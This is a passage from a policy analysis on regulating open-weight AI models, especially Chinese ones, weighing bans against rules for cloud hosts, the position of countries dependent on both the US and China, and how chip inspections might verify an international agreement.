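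An outright ban would go further, reducing dependence on Chinese suppliers and protecting American developers' sales. A source quoted by Axios says leading American laboratories or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months. But a ban would do almost nothing against hackers, who would keep their copies or download new ones abroad. The burden would fall on legitimate users. Chatham House cites an estimate by the investment firm A16Z that 80 per cent of start-ups using open models depend on Chinese ones. It advises Britain not to follow if Washington tightens its restrictions.

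Security teams would also lose a useful tool. Hugging Face said GLM-5.2 helped it analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions from the July break-in in hours instead of days.

### Rules for companies that host the models

Most people who use open-weight models use them through a cloud company. A government can regulate that company even if the developer is outside its jurisdiction, and the Trump administration has considered an executive order that would impose security requirements and liability on American hosts of Chinese models. Such rules could help a lot, because hosts can add the kind of guardrails that made DeepSeek's V4 Pro more resistant to attack in Concordia AI's tests.

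Hosts would have to pay for filters and monitoring, and the filters would mistakenly block some legitimate security work. Ball warns that rules strict enough to scare off the large cloud companies would drive start-ups to "sketchier providers". The rules also wouldn't affect criminals who have their own chips. Even so, they would probably improve safety more than a ban would and cost less, especially if they covered every powerful open-weight model and not only Chinese ones.

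Current rules tend not to cover open models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing the hacking abilities of frontier models leaves them out. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, would go beyond regulating hosts and ban companies from publishing models with dangerous abilities. He says a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. Only Beijing or the developer could enforce such a ban on a Chinese model.

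### Countries that depend on both powers

National Law Review reports that Chinese models handled about 61 per cent of the text processed on the marketplace OpenRouter in mid-2026. The worldwide share is probably lower, because OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers looking for a good price. But Stanford HAI found a similar pattern on Hugging Face, where 63 per cent of new modified models in September 2025 were based on Chinese ones.

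Countries worried about being cut off cannot safely rely on American models instead. At the G7 summit in June, President Macron warned that America could "turn off the switch" from one day to the next, and the Commerce Department's order on Fable and Mythos illustrated this risk. A Chinese model cannot be turned off this way once it has been downloaded. However, Shivam (2026) points out in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that the proposed controls make the supply of future models less certain for Indian companies that build on DeepSeek and Qwen.

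Indonesia, Malaysia and Brazil are under pressure from both sides. They belong to WAICO, and Washington's November rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to them. According to The Vanguard USA, the Commerce Department said it could respond with import restrictions or blacklisting if countries tolerate evasion. Malaysia therefore has to satisfy American officials to get the chips it would use to run Chinese models.

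A country in this position can still keep tested copies of several models, so that no single supplier can interrupt service at a hospital or tax office. It can also adopt other governments' published tests, add its own in local languages, and require domestic hosts to use guardrails. This work requires a few dozen specialists but not a frontier laboratory. Richer employers will try to hire those specialists, and smaller countries could share a team.

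### Verifying an agreement

Only a verified agreement would directly address the claim that China will not slow down, because it would let each side check that the other was slowing down. Pause AI wants a treaty with enforcement, and Amodei's plan ends with global coordination. Scientists from both countries have called for research on verification.

Inspectors would probably start with chips. A leading training run uses so many chips for so long that its data centre is hard to hide. It is harder to tell what the chips are doing, since they can either train a new model or run an old one for customers. Inspectors might need access to the operator's records, which would also reveal trade secrets and perhaps military work. A limit on compute would also become looser every year as developers learned to train better models with the same amount.

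Washington has already created a small part of such a system for another purpose. The November rule requires overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies to identify their end users, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026). A treaty could build on those records, but they cover only American chips outside China. Inspectors would also have to count Huawei's chips in Chinese data centres and American chips in the United States. If more Chinese companies switch to Huawei, Washington will be able to learn less from Nvidia's sales.
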